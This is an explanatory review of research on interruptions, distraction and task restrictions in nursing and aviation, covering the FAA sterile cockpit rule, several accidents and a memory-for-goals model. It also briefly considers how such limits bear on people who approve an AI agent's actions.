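# Human Supervision of Automated Systems: How Interruptions and Limits on Side Activity Affect Error

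## What counts as an interruption, a task restriction and supervision

In human supervision of automated systems, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Pilots do this when the autopilot is on, as do operators in power stations and a growing number of people who use AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs on a computer with little direction. The work depends on attention, which is easily diverted. Much of what researchers know about the effects of distraction comes from tasks that people do by hand, mainly flying aircraft and giving medicines. Airlines and hospitals have responded by limiting side activity, for example by banning small talk when a plane is near the ground or questions to a nurse who is preparing drugs. Whether such limits reduce error, and whether the same is true for people who supervise machines, depends partly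 on the definitions of interruption and error, which researchers have not agreed on.

### A nurse and a telephone

An interruption is an event that makes a person suspend a task before finishing it and attend to something else. For example, a nurse is interrupted if the telephone rings while she is drawing a drug into a syringe, and she puts the syringe down, takes the call and returns to the drug two minutes later. Distraction is a wider term for anything that draws attention from a task, whether or not the person suspends it. If the nurse lets the phone ring, but the noise slows her down and she has to read the scale on the syringe twice, she is distracted. If she holds the phone under her chin and talks while she fills the syringe, she is multitasking.

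Sanderson and Grundgeiger (2014), in *How do interruptions affect clinician performance in healthcare?*, argue that a ringing phone or an alarm is an interruption only if the person stops work for a measurable time. If she hears the phone and carries on exactly as before, there is no interruption to record. An observer therefore cannot count interruptions by counting rings or alarms.

Published definitions of distraction and interruption differ, and some contradict each other. Sanderson and Grundgeiger reserve "distraction" for cases where attention is only partly diverted and the work continues. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, use it as the umbrella term that includes interruptions. Monteiro, Avelar and Pedreira (2015), in *Interruptions of nurses' activities and patient safety*, class distractions as one type of interruption.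 The choice of definition affects the counts. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*, followed 11 nurses through 22 shifts in a South Korean hospital and recorded 1,862 interruptions. In about half of them, the nurse kept working on the original task while dealing with the new one. A strict definition excludes those cases and leaves 943, so two observers of the same ward could report rates that differ by a factor of about two.

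Hong and Lee also recorded other ways a nurse can respond when somebody wants her attention: switching to the new task, postponing it, refusing it or passing it to a colleague. A nurse who answers "in a minute" and keeps pouring has some control over when she switches tasks, which many laboratory experiments do not allow.

A task restriction is a rule or design that bars non-essential activity during a critical period, which is a stretch of work defined in advance because an error there is unusually likely or harmful. The best-known example is aviation's sterile cockpit rule, which keeps airline crews to essential duties during critical phases of flight. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) describes a French trial of a hospital version. Nurses wore a blue reflective vest with a notice on the back that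 they were preparing medication, and a poster at the entrance to the unit asked patients and relatives not to interrupt them unless the need was urgent. A telephone that diverts calls during the medication round would be a restriction by design. Restrictions can also cover activity that workers choose themselves. For example, a restriction could forbid an anaesthetist to read email beside a stable patient, even though no one has interrupted the anaesthetist.

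### Doing, monitoring and approving

A nurse who injects a drug with a syringe is doing the task herself. If a pump delivers the drug and she watches the pump, she is monitoring. If software proposes each dose and waits for her permission to give it, she is approving.

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person acts through a machine in this way. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer senses its surroundings and acts on them by itself. An autopilot that holds an altitude fits this definition because it measures the altitude and moves the controls itself. In the broad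 sense, a computer need only condense raw data into a display or turn a short command into detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Either way, the work is intermittent and involves more thinking than skilled movement.

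Under the strict definition of supervision, the computer works with what Sheridan and Hennessy call "blanket authorization". Approval prompts are a special case. In an approval prompt, an AI agent asks a person to allow or refuse its next action, so each action requires a separate decision.

An interruption does different damage in each role. While the nurse is filling the syringe she has to remember which step she has reached and what she has already checked, and a phone call takes her away from all of it. While she is watching the pump she has less of a sequence to lose, but the pump may fail when her back is turned. Here some interruptions are also part of the design. Sheridan and Hennessy want a good system to alert its supervisor to failures, and an alarm that waited for a convenient moment would be useless. (Monitoring has troubles of its own that need no interruption at all, among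 them automation complacency and automation bias, the habits of checking a machine too little and of following it in place of one's own check.)

An approver's work consists of answering interruptions, because an agent that never stopped to ask would be acting without approval. When a programmer writes her own code while an agent works on another part of the project, each prompt interrupts her coding but is also her only chance to refuse an action before the agent takes it. A task restriction that silenced the prompts would protect her code but remove her oversight, unless the agent also had to wait. A rule designed for the medication room therefore cannot simply be applied to approval prompts. Prompts can still do harm by coming too often or catching her in the middle of something else, but any remedy has to preserve her chance to refuse.

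### Errors out of how many?

A count of errors means little until one knows how many chances there were to make them. Berdot and colleagues use the "opportunity for error", which is any dose that the prescriber ordered, given or not, plus any dose that a nurse gave without an order. The error rate is then

error rate = (opportunities with at least one error ÷ all opportunities) × 100.

In the units without vests, 210 of 3,373 opportunities (6.23%) contained an error during the main period of the trial. A forgotten dose counts as an error, and a dose that was both too large and badly prepared counts as only one. Berdot and colleagues did not count late doses because they considered timing errors hard to observe and of relatively little consequence for the patient.

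Defining or counting errors differently changes the error rate. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, watched 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 medications, and found at least one clinical error in 25.0% of them. They used their own list of twelve indicators, so the gap between 25% and 6% doesn't show whether Australian or French nurses are more careful. In the same study, 25.3% of the administrations without any interruption contained an error, but a summary from Macquarie University gives three errors for every ten such administrations. Both figures can be right because one dose can contain several errors. Other researchers count errors per shift or per hour, which mixes carelessness with workload, because a nurse who gives sixty doses has three times as many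 chances to make an error as one who gives twenty.

Relative and absolute increases are also easy to confuse. Westbrook and colleagues associated each interruption with a 12.7% relative increase in clinical errors, which would raise a starting rate of 25.3% to roughly 28.5%. A reader who adds the two percentages and gets 38% makes the effect of one interruption about four times too large. For major errors, the estimated risk was 2.3% with no interruptions and 4.7% with four. This is a doubling in relative terms and a rise of 2.4 percentage points in absolute terms, or about one more major error for every 42 doses with four interruptions. Deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile requires knowing the absolute increase and how often such doses occur. They cannot have been common in Sydney, where only about 175 of the 4,271 administrations had three or more interruptions.

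An error also doesn't necessarily cause an injury. Westbrook and colleagues counted procedural failures, such as a lapse in sterile technique, separately from clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. At least one procedural failure occurred in 74.4% of drug administrations. They graded severity by the harm an error could do to a patient, and in the French trial a committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists judged that most errors had no clinical impact. A claim that interruptions "cause errors" may therefore refer to anything from a skipped formality to a dangerous overdose, so it helps to check which errors it covers.

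### Hits, misses and false alarms

Errors in monitoring and approving need to be counted differently, because the person is sorting good from bad. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 1,000 actions proposed by an AI agent, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer refuses | 15 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer allows | 5 (misses) | 931 (correct passes) |
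| Total | 20 | 980 |

The hit rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false alarm rate is only 49 out of 980, or 5%, but harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones that 49 of the 64 refusals are mistaken. The overall accuracy of 94.6% is misleading, because a reviewer who allowed everything without reading it would stop no harmful actions and still score 98%.

Hits and false alarms also tend to move together. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more harmful actions and refuse more harmless ones, without getting better at telling them apart. One needs both rates to distinguish greater suspicion from better judgment, but research on interruption often reports only one. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash et al., 2014) found that 16 of 18 nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic made errors in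 verifying the volume in a syringe when interrupted. This is a proportion of nurses rather than of syringes, and it does not show how often a nurse would have rejected a correct syringe.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report can show how an error came about. AHRQ PSNet's *Caution Interrupted*, a commentary on a US hospital case, describes a nurse who did not recognise that she had received the wrong drug. The commentary attributes this partly to the task, because nurses seldom have to question the pharmacy about a drug and nothing in the work prompted her to take the steps in order. But a case report cannot give a rate, because nobody writes up the nurse who took the same call and noticed the mistake. An experiment can show cause, because the researcher decides who gets interrupted and when, but it is less realistic. Sanderson and Grundgeiger warn that a tightly controlled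 laboratory study may establish that interruptions cause errors in its own task and still be a poor guide to a ward, unless somebody has first checked that the two make similar demands. Simulators with working nurses and actors, like the one Prakash and colleagues used, fall somewhere between the laboratory and the ward.

Observing people at work is realistic but sacrifices experimental control. A complicated dose, for example, takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for an interruption and more room for a mistake, so the two will occur together even if neither causes the other. In the Sydney study, the result depends on which administrations are compared. Subtracting the uninterrupted administrations from the published totals shows that 560 of the 2,266 with any interruption contained a clinical error. That is 24.7%, slightly less than the 25.3% among those without. The excess of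 errors appears among administrations with several interruptions and in the study's statistical model, so the finding is more complicated than "interrupted nurses make more errors". Many observational studies do not record errors at all. Of the 19 emergency department studies that Klanjšek and colleagues reviewed, one measured them directly.

A randomised trial assigns the protection by chance, so other differences between the groups should roughly balance out. Berdot and colleagues randomised whole hospital units, since nurses on the same unit could hardly work under different rules. Such a trial is the best test of whether a particular restriction reduces errors, but a weaker test of the theory behind the restriction, because a vest that doesn't reduce errors may simply have failed to prevent interruptions.

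### Interruptions that carry information

Most of this research starts from the assumption that interruptions are bad. In *Obstacles to research on the effects of interruptions in healthcare*, Grundgeiger, Dekker and colleagues (2015) point out that an interruption can also be an intervention, as when a colleague calls out to stop somebody who is about to make a mistake. They note that hospital researchers like to cite the sterile cockpit but less often mention that airlines train copilots to speak up about safety even if it means interrupting the captain.

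It is hard to say how many interruptions are useful in this way. Monteiro and colleagues report studies in which around nine in ten interruptions had negative consequences, but those consequences included delay, and almost any interruption delays something. Klanjšek and colleagues found accounts of interruptions that passed on urgent information or that a colleague made to prevent an error, but no proof that patients did better as a result. Although the case for keeping such interruptions rests more on common sense than on measured outcomes, it is still strong. A nurse about to give a drug to the wrong patient needs somebody to interrupt her, and a ward with no interruptions would lose that warning.

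## The sterile cockpit rule and the accidents behind it

The sterile cockpit rule is a short US aviation regulation that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published on 19 January 1981. It has two identically worded sections, 14 CFR 121.542 for airlines and 14 CFR 135.100 for air taxis and other small commercial operators. The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) gives the agency's reasons for the rule and its replies to comments on the proposal, so readers can check what evidence the agency had and how well it fitted the rule.

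### What the rule forbids, and when

During a critical phase of flight, an airline may not require, and a crew member may not perform, any duty not needed to operate the aircraft safely. Examples in the rule include radio calls to order galley supplies or confirm passengers' connections, announcements that promote the airline or point out the sights, and filling in payroll forms. A separate paragraph covers voluntary activities, such as eating a meal, chatting or reading something unrelated to the flight. No crew member may do anything that could distract a colleague from flying duties, and the captain may not allow it. This extends to an off-duty pilot in the jump seat, the cockpit's spare seat. The FAA described the banned talk as dialogue unrelated to the safe operation of the aircraft, and gave politics and the passing scenery as examples.

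The rule does not apply to private pilots. One commenter wanted it placed in the regulations that cover all pilots, but the FAA thought this impractical because private flying is so varied, and unnecessary because private flights do not carry the travelling public.

In August 1980 the FAA proposed to treat everything except cruise as a critical phase. Several commenters objected that a short flight may have almost no cruise, so its crew would be under the restriction nearly from gate to gate. They asked for a fixed altitude instead. The FAA agreed, and in the final rule a critical phase includes all ground operations involving taxi, take-off and landing, and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. A crew may therefore chat while climbing through 12,000 feet or cruising at 8,000 feet, but not while descending through 8,000 feet. "Taxi" means that the aircraft is moving on the ground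 under its own power, so the rule does not cover checks that pilots make while parked at the gate.

A fixed altitude of 10,000 feet is easy to remember but fits some flights badly. In *The Sterile Cockpit*, an article for a NASA safety bulletin, Sumwalt (1993) quotes a commuter pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude. The flight had cruised at 8,000 feet, and the crew were used to talking throughout the route. The pilot suggested that such flights start the quiet period at a set distance from the airport. A conversation with a colleague in the jump seat made another pilot slow to reduce speed on the way into Denver. The rule's altitude is measured from sea level, and Denver is more than 5,000 feet up, so the quiet period starts much closer to the ground there than at a coastal airport.

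Some airlines use other limits, according to SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference. Some keep the cockpit sterile up to 18,000 feet, and others start the sterile period at the top of the descent. The European regulation quoted there, since replaced, was narrower than the American one. It covered take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, and did not mention taxiing.

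The US rule was due to take effect on 18 May 1981, but the FAA postponed it twice, to 18 July, because the White House budget office wanted more time to review it. The rule did not apply during cruise. In 2014, some years after the pilots of Northwest 188 became absorbed in their laptops, the FAA banned pilots' personal use of laptops and similar devices throughout the flight.

### The 475 incident reports

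The FAA's main statistical evidence came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a programme that NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report things that went wrong. *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, by Cheaney and Billings, who worked on the programme, explains that NASA guarantees anonymity and that those who report promptly get limited protection from penalties. The programme received more than 25,000 reports in roughly its first four years, and over 80% of them described human error.

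One commenter asked how many of these reports the FAA had used and whether it had picked them at random. The agency answered that it had reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction from July 1976 to March 1980, but it did not say how it had chosen them. It published the following counts; the percentages are added here.

| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude alert | 209 | 44% |
| Aircraft equipment malfunction | 91 | 19% |
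| Cockpit display | 60 | 13% |
| Checklist | 40 | 8% |
| Ground proximity warning system | 39 | 8% |
| False alarms | 20 | 4% |
| Alerts and warnings | 16 | 3% |
| Total | 475 | |

None of these categories covers the conversation, paperwork or passenger announcements that the rule restricts. The FAA wrote that it had "also reviewed" reports about paperwork, public address systems, flight attendants, company radio calls and extraneous conversation, but it gave no numbers for them, so readers cannot tell how many reports involved idle talk.

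It is also unclear what the categories describe. The FAA introduced them as headings in the computer database and gave, for each, the number of reports in which somebody had judged that distraction caused the error. "Altitude alert" could therefore mean that an alert distracted the crew, or that a crew distracted by something else missed the alert. If it means the second, some of the 209 reports may well involve chatter. The FAA added that one report could touch on several categories, yet the column adds up to exactly 475. Either each report went under a single heading, or 475 counts entries and there were fewer separate reports.

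The table supports the weaker claim that distraction of some kind was often involved in the errors pilots reported. It is poor evidence for banning non-essential activity in particular. If anything, a reader who took the categories at face value would conclude that the FAA should have been redesigning alarms.

NASA had published better evidence on this point in 1979, in William Monan's study of 169 airline reports involving distraction. According to Cheaney and Billings, the study divided the distractions into two classes. One came from work unrelated to flying the aircraft: announcements, messages to the company about departure and arrival times, logbook entries, passengers' problems and badly timed conversation. The other came from flying itself, including checklists, watching for other aircraft, talking to controllers, handling minor faults and avoiding bad weather. Monan traced much of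 the first class to company procedures designed for passengers' comfort and service. This is a good argument for a rule that restrains the airline as well as the pilot, since a captain can hardly ignore an announcement that the company's manual requires.

Monan's study is limited because its classification relied on the expertise of the investigator, an experienced airline pilot and safety researcher, and used no statistics. Cheaney and Billings do not give the number of reports in each class. They also describe a 1980 study in which NASA's staff compared 77 reports that involved fatigue with a similar set that did not, to see whether the errors differed. Nobody had made such a comparison for distraction when the FAA wrote its rule.

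### Charlotte and San Diego

The FAA also relied on accidents and discussed two of them. On 11 September 1974, Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 was approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, through patches of dense ground fog when it hit the ground 3.3 miles short of the runway. US Deadly Events' *Eastern Airlines Flight 212 Approach Crash in Fog, Charlotte, NC* puts the death toll at 72 of the 82 people on board, including one who initially survived but died 29 days later. The cockpit voice recorder had picked up the pilots discussing politics and used cars during the descent.

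The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, attributed the crash to the crew's "lack of altitude awareness at critical points during the approach". It blamed this on poor cockpit discipline, saying the crew had not followed prescribed procedures, which included calling out altitudes during the descent. These callouts would have drawn both pilots' attention to how low they were. The accident fits the rule well because the talk was plainly unnecessary, the aircraft was near the ground, and the pilots neglected a task that required them to look at an instrument and speak.

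The San Diego accident is a worse fit. On 25 September 1978, Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) Flight 182, a Boeing 727, was coming in to land when it collided with a small Cessna. The accident killed 144 people in the two aircraft and on the ground. Controllers had warned the airline crew about the Cessna. The crew reported seeing it, but then lost sight of it and did not make this clear to the controller. The recorder also picked up irrelevant conversation in the cockpit, where an off-duty captain was travelling.

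In its preamble, the FAA named this collision as one in which investigators had found extraneous conversation "to play a part". Later in the same document, it quoted the NTSB as saying that "Although the conversation was not causal", it showed the dangers of such a cockpit environment during descent and approach. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the FAA used the talk as a partial explanation of the crash, while the NTSB treated it as a sign of a bad habit.

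The FAA did answer a commenter who argued that it should not cite the report while the Air Line Pilots Association was asking the NTSB to reconsider the probable cause of the collision. The agency pointed out that the pilots' petition did not dispute what the NTSB had written about the conversation. That reply is fair, but it does not rebut the point that the conversation was "not causal."

Later accounts have dropped the qualification. AOPA's *Proficient Pilot Deadly Distractions*, a column for private pilots, reports that investigators thought the collision would probably not have happened without the distraction, and that the collision led to the rule. The claim about the investigators contradicts the passage that the FAA quoted. The claim about the rule's origin is roughly right, although the Charlotte crash and the incident reports also contributed.

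### The objections

Eighteen comments reached the FAA. The NTSB approved without reservation, and most of the others supported the aim while asking for changes.

Several commenters thought the rule too vague because its list of banned activities was open-ended. They wanted each airline to write its own procedure and submit it for approval. The FAA replied that the rule was clear because it barred any duty or activity not related to safety. This only partly answers the complaint. Payroll forms are easy to classify, but a pilot may be unsure whether a question about the next leg's fuel or a new colleague's experience with ice relates to safety. The open wording does have the advantage of covering distractions nobody had thought of in 1981.

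Others doubted that the FAA could enforce the rule. The agency planned to review companies' manuals and to check pilots by having inspectors ride along on flights, as they already did. Reviewing manuals is probably effective against duties that a company imposes, but pilots would probably chat less than usual with an inspector in the cockpit.

Some airlines already had quiet-cockpit procedures, and several commenters thought these were enough. The FAA replied that voluntary efforts had not been "totally successful", citing hundreds of recent incident reports. It also said that it could not enforce company policy. The existing ban on careless or reckless flying did not mention non-essential activity.

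One commenter who favoured the rule wanted taxiing left out because accidents on the ground are so rare. The FAA cited the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, and a December 1972 collision in which a DC-9 hit a taxiing Convair 880, killing ten. These cases show that an error on the ground can be catastrophic. The FAA did not claim that idle talk or needless duties had caused either collision.

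Some objections were that the rule might itself do harm. One commenter feared that a silent cockpit could hide the early stages of a pilot's incapacitation, because a pilot who is chatting will notice when the other stops answering. The FAA disagreed because crews learn to recognise several other symptoms, though it did not name them. Pilots in a sterile cockpit also still exchange checklist items and altitude calls, so one should notice at the next exchange if the other doesn't respond.

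Another commenter argued that conversation can keep a crew alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in this argument and cited it as one reason for narrowing the definition of a critical phase. It judged that the final ban would do no harm because it covered a relatively short part of a flight. Neither side offered measurements, but the compromise is sensible because boredom is more likely in a long cruise than on an approach, when the pilots are busy.

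The FAA gave a similar answer to a commenter who expected distrust between pilots and cabin crew. But the rule also leaves flight attendants with a difficult decision about when to call the cockpit. The FAA said that they could report a serious illness or disturbance but not a broken coffee maker, and it left the cases in between to judgment and training. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety organisation, has since suggested reasons to call during the sterile period, including smoke, fluid leaks, unusual noises, signs of a de-icing problem and anything else the senior flight attendant considers relevant. A list like this reduces the risk that the restriction will keep attendants from warning the pilots, although it depends on the attendant recognising what is relevant.

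### Idle talk and necessary work in other accidents

A crew can lose track of the aircraft even while doing legitimate work. The standard example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972, killing about 100 people. As it approached Miami, the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on, and the crew broke off the landing to investigate. According to a 1998 article by Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt in the same NASA bulletin, the crew became preoccupied with the light and did not notice that somebody had accidentally disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft descended slowly into the swamp.

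The sterile cockpit rule would not have helped, because pilots have to find out whether their landing gear is down. A better safeguard is to have one pilot do nothing but fly while the other deals with the fault, as Dismukes and colleagues recommend for abnormal situations.

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed on take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 156 people. The NTSB found that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, were extended. During taxi, controllers had assigned a different runway, so the first officer had to get updated airport information and check that the aircraft was light enough for the new runway. This necessary work came at about the time when the crew would normally have set the flaps. A warning that should have sounded did not, because it had no electrical power.

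A year later, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps and slats in the wrong position, and 14 people died. The crew had spent part of a long taxi chatting with a flight attendant, in breach of the rule. The NTSB blamed poor cockpit discipline and the failure of the take-off warning. The pilots did reach the flaps on their checklist, and the first officer gave the correct response even though the flaps were not set. The conversation therefore did not make them skip the item, though it may have encouraged a casual attitude.

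Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. While the plane was below 10,000 feet, its pilots had talked about their careers and their experience of icing. The aircraft became too slow, a stall warning activated, and the captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The NTSB found that his response was the probable cause and that the crew's failures to follow sterile cockpit procedures and monitor airspeed contributed to the crash.

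*Issue Number 4* (Mellone, George and Sumwalt, 1993), the bulletin that carried Sumwalt's article, describes another case. A Dash 7 was flying at 560 feet in an area where the published minimum was 1,200 when it hit high ground about five nautical miles from its destination, killing 36 people. The pilot had been talking to a passenger in the jump seat, and investigators thought the conversation had probably distracted the crew.

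The rule addresses what happened at Charlotte, Dallas and Buffalo, but not what happened in the Everglades or at Detroit, where the competing activity was part of the job. Delta 1141 and Colgan 3407 crashed after the rule took effect, so a ban does not guarantee compliance. Investigators also named other failures in both cases, and it is hard to know how much difference silence would have made.

### What pilots told NASA

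Incident reports far outnumber accidents, and NASA's researchers returned to them after 1981. Sumwalt reviewed 63 reports that ASRS analysts had already marked as relevant to the sterile cockpit rule. Altitude deviations accounted for 48% of the reports. Course deviations, errors involving runways, and distractions with no particular consequence accounted for 14% each. In 8% the crew took off or landed without clearance, and one report (2%) involved a near collision in the air.

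Conversation between crew members was the most common breach, although Sumwalt gives no figure for it. Almost a quarter of the reports involved flight attendants visiting or calling the cockpit. Five involved conversation with someone in the jump seat, and two involved sightseeing.

The distractions in the accounts that Mellone and colleagues print were ordinary. A flight attendant came in to ask about the arrival gate because a passenger with a wheelchair had a connection. The crew then lined up with the wrong runway and found another jet about 100 feet away. On an approach to Pittsburgh in snow and fog, the captain chatted "incessantly" and pointed out the sights, and the crew believed afterwards that they had landed without permission. The first officer blamed the captain's lack of professionalism and the other crew members' lack of courage, since neither of them had been willing to ask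 the captain to be quiet. The rule gives a junior pilot grounds to object in such cases, but the pilot still has to be willing to do so.

Some of the distractions came from outside the aircraft. One crew was flying through heavy rain, with thunderstorms and reported wind shear, when a tower controller insisted on knowing whether their gate was free. The rule restricts only airlines and the people in the cockpit, so it didn't prohibit the controller from asking.

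Dismukes and colleagues looked at a wider set of cases: 107 reports in which one task had competed with another, whether or not anybody had broken the rule. In 69% of the cases where crews neglected something, they had failed to monitor either the aircraft or the pilot who was controlling it. The competing activities mostly belonged to four groups:

| What occupied the crew | Reports, out of 107 |
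|---|---|
| Communication | 68 |
| Head-down work, such as programming the flight computer | 22 |
| Responding to an abnormal situation | 19 |
| Searching for other aircraft | 11 |

These numbers add up to 120, so some reports must belong to more than one group. Communication was by far the largest group, at 64% of reports, but Dismukes and colleagues found that most of the discussions were pertinent to the flight, which the rule permits. The figure therefore supports a ban on chatter less strongly than it first appears to. In one case, a captain was coaching a newly hired first officer through the arrival into Los Angeles. The first officer was too overloaded to level off, and the aircraft sank 400 feet below its assigned altitude. The captain, who was busy talking, did not realise that the speed brakes were out.

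Dismukes and colleagues therefore recommended changing when tasks are done. They noted that many of the discussions could have waited, and advised pilots to suspend conversation as the aircraft nears an assigned altitude or a turn. Pilots can also brief the approach while still in cruise, and airlines could move checklist items from the taxi to the quieter period before engine start. This advice covers essential work as well as idle talk, so it applies to cases that the 1981 rule misses. But it is harder to turn into law, because someone has to judge what can wait.

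The two reviews differ mostly because the researchers selected reports differently. Sumwalt started with likely breaches of the rule, so idle conversation was common in his sample, while Dismukes and colleagues started with competing tasks and found that these were mainly work. Neither sample shows what share of all cockpit errors comes from idle talk.

### The flights on which nothing happened

All of this evidence begins with something going wrong. To learn whether chatting makes an error more likely, one also needs to know how often crews chat on flights without errors. Suppose that *p* is the share of crews who were chatting among flights with an error, and *q* is the share among flights without one. Then

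odds ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)].

Serious errors are rare, so this ratio is close to how many times more likely an error is when the crew chats. In an invented example, half of the crews who made an error had been chatting. If half of all the other crews chat too, the ratio is 1 and chatting makes no difference. If only 10% of them chat, the ratio is 9. The accident files would look the same in both cases, because they contain information only about *p*.

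Sumwalt's 63 reports don't provide even that, because almost all of them were included because of a suspected breach. Accident investigations have a related problem. Investigators listen closely to the voice recording after a crash and notice any idle talk, but nobody listens that closely to recordings from the thousands of flights that landed safely.

Even a high ratio would not prove that conversation causes accidents. A captain who chats on the approach may also be careless about checklists, and stopping the chatter would not correct that. The NTSB's phrase "poor cockpit discipline" covers both behaviors.

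Observations of ordinary flights can fill part of the gap. For *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi watched crews prepare for scheduled airline flights and found that many varied events drew them away from their prescribed duties. Interruption is evidently a normal part of the work, so finding one before an accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Their detailed account covers preparation before the flight, much of which takes place at the gate, where the rule does not apply, so it does not provide *q* for chatter on an approach.

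Voluntary reports have their own biases. Dismukes and colleagues point out that pilots may be more likely to report an error that a controller can see, such as a wrong altitude, than a missed checklist item that only the crew knows about. Pilots who want protection from a penalty have much more reason to report the error a controller can see. This could explain some of the altitude deviations that dominate Sumwalt's list.

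The number of reports is also an unreliable guide to how often distractions occur. In a report to Congress on flight deck distractions, the FAA (2015) counted 11 distraction events in the ASRS archives for 2011 to 2013, although its yearly figures add up to ten. ASRS was receiving about 90,000 reports a year. Dismukes and colleagues had earlier assembled 107 reports of competing tasks for a single article. Distraction is unlikely to have almost vanished in between, so the difference presumably reflects how analysts searched for and coded the reports. A second reporting system, run through individual airlines, produced 864 distraction events over about the same three years. The FAA acknowledged that it had no absolute figures on how often distractions occur, because nobody has to report them.

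### Did the rule reduce errors?

No one appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of the rule's effect. The editor's note in the bulletin by Mellone and colleagues credits the rule with reducing the hazards of cockpit distraction but gives no figures, and adds that recent reports showed a need to revisit the subject. SKYbrary describes airlines' voluntary versions as widely followed and valuable, also without data. The FAA's figures for 2011 to 2013 start three decades after the rule took effect, so they can't be used for a before-and-after comparison.

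The rule's effect would be hard to measure now. The reporting system had existed for only five years when the rule took effect, and the volume of reports was still growing. After July 1981, a pilot who mentioned chatting below 10,000 feet was also admitting to a violation, which might have discouraged some pilots from mentioning it and led others to report in order to get the limited immunity. Airlines were also changing how they trained crews to work together, and cockpits were gaining new warning systems, so even a clear fall in accidents would have several possible explanations.

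Private pilots offer a possible comparison, since the rule never applied to them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a US agency believes they are more likely to have distraction-related accidents, partly because they are exempt. But private pilots also often fly alone, with less training and in simpler aircraft, and no one seems to have separated the effect of the rule from these differences.

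The rule may work despite the lack of a measurement. It is easy to follow, since pilots can postpone payroll forms and small talk by a few minutes, and the Charlotte crash shows how such activity could contribute to a disaster. A regulator could reasonably adopt it on that basis. But hospitals that later copied the idea had no estimate from aviation of how many errors it would prevent, and a nurse's work has no equivalent of 10,000 feet to mark where the critical period begins.

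## Why an interruption makes people lose their place

Memory research describes what people must remember during an interruption and when they are likely to forget it, so it suggests which moments in a nurse's work are most vulnerable. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) uses one of the main theories, the memory-for-goals model, to explain how people put an intention aside and pick it up again.

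### Goals as ordinary memories

A goal in this sense is an intention to do something, such as checking the label on a vial. In Altmann and Trafton's model, goals have no special storage. They fade like other memories, and other memories interfere with them. Many earlier theories instead treated goals as a stack, where a new goal goes on top and, when the person finishes it, the one below is perfectly preserved. Somebody with such a memory would return from a phone call to exactly the right step. Altmann and Trafton argue that psychologists adopted the stack because it made problem solving easier to simulate, and later came to treat this convenience as a fact about the mind.

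The goal with the highest activation, a measure of how readily it comes to mind, directs what a person does. Activation depends partly on the goal's history:

m = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here m is the activation, ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the goal's age in seconds. Retrieving a goal strengthens it, and time weakens it. Because of the square root, a goal four times as old needs only twice as many retrievals to be equally active.

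Finished goals fade gradually too. A nurse preparing her fifth drug of the morning still has traces of the first four in memory. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the strongest competing goal. A goal above this level is more likely to come to mind than any of the older ones, but not certain to, because activation fluctuates randomly from moment to moment.

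A new goal therefore has to rise above the interference level before it can direct behaviour. People achieve this by strengthening it, which in the model means retrieving it about ten times a second for a short while. But a goal that is strong now will be a strong competitor later. Suppose that a person forms a new goal every t seconds and retrieves each one n times at the start. The paper's appendix then gives

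interference level = ln(n) − ½ ln(t) − s ln(1/(2s) − 1),

where s is the amount of random noise. Altmann and Trafton set s at 0.3. They took t from existing data on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a pile of discs between pegs, where a new goal arose about every seven seconds. With these values, a goal that gets 1.5 seconds of strengthening peaks about 0.65 above the interference level. With three seconds the margin is only about 0.30, because the old goals are stronger as well. Half a second is too little for a different reason: the goal fades beyond recall before the next one arrives.

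The best compromise is between one and two seconds. Players spent 2.4 seconds per goal on moves that needed planning, which leaves some time for working out the next goal. The two figures agree reasonably well, although Altmann and Trafton call their estimate intentionally vague. Nobody interrupted these players, who suspended goals because the puzzle required it, so applying the model to interruptions such as telephones and alarms was an extrapolation in 2002.

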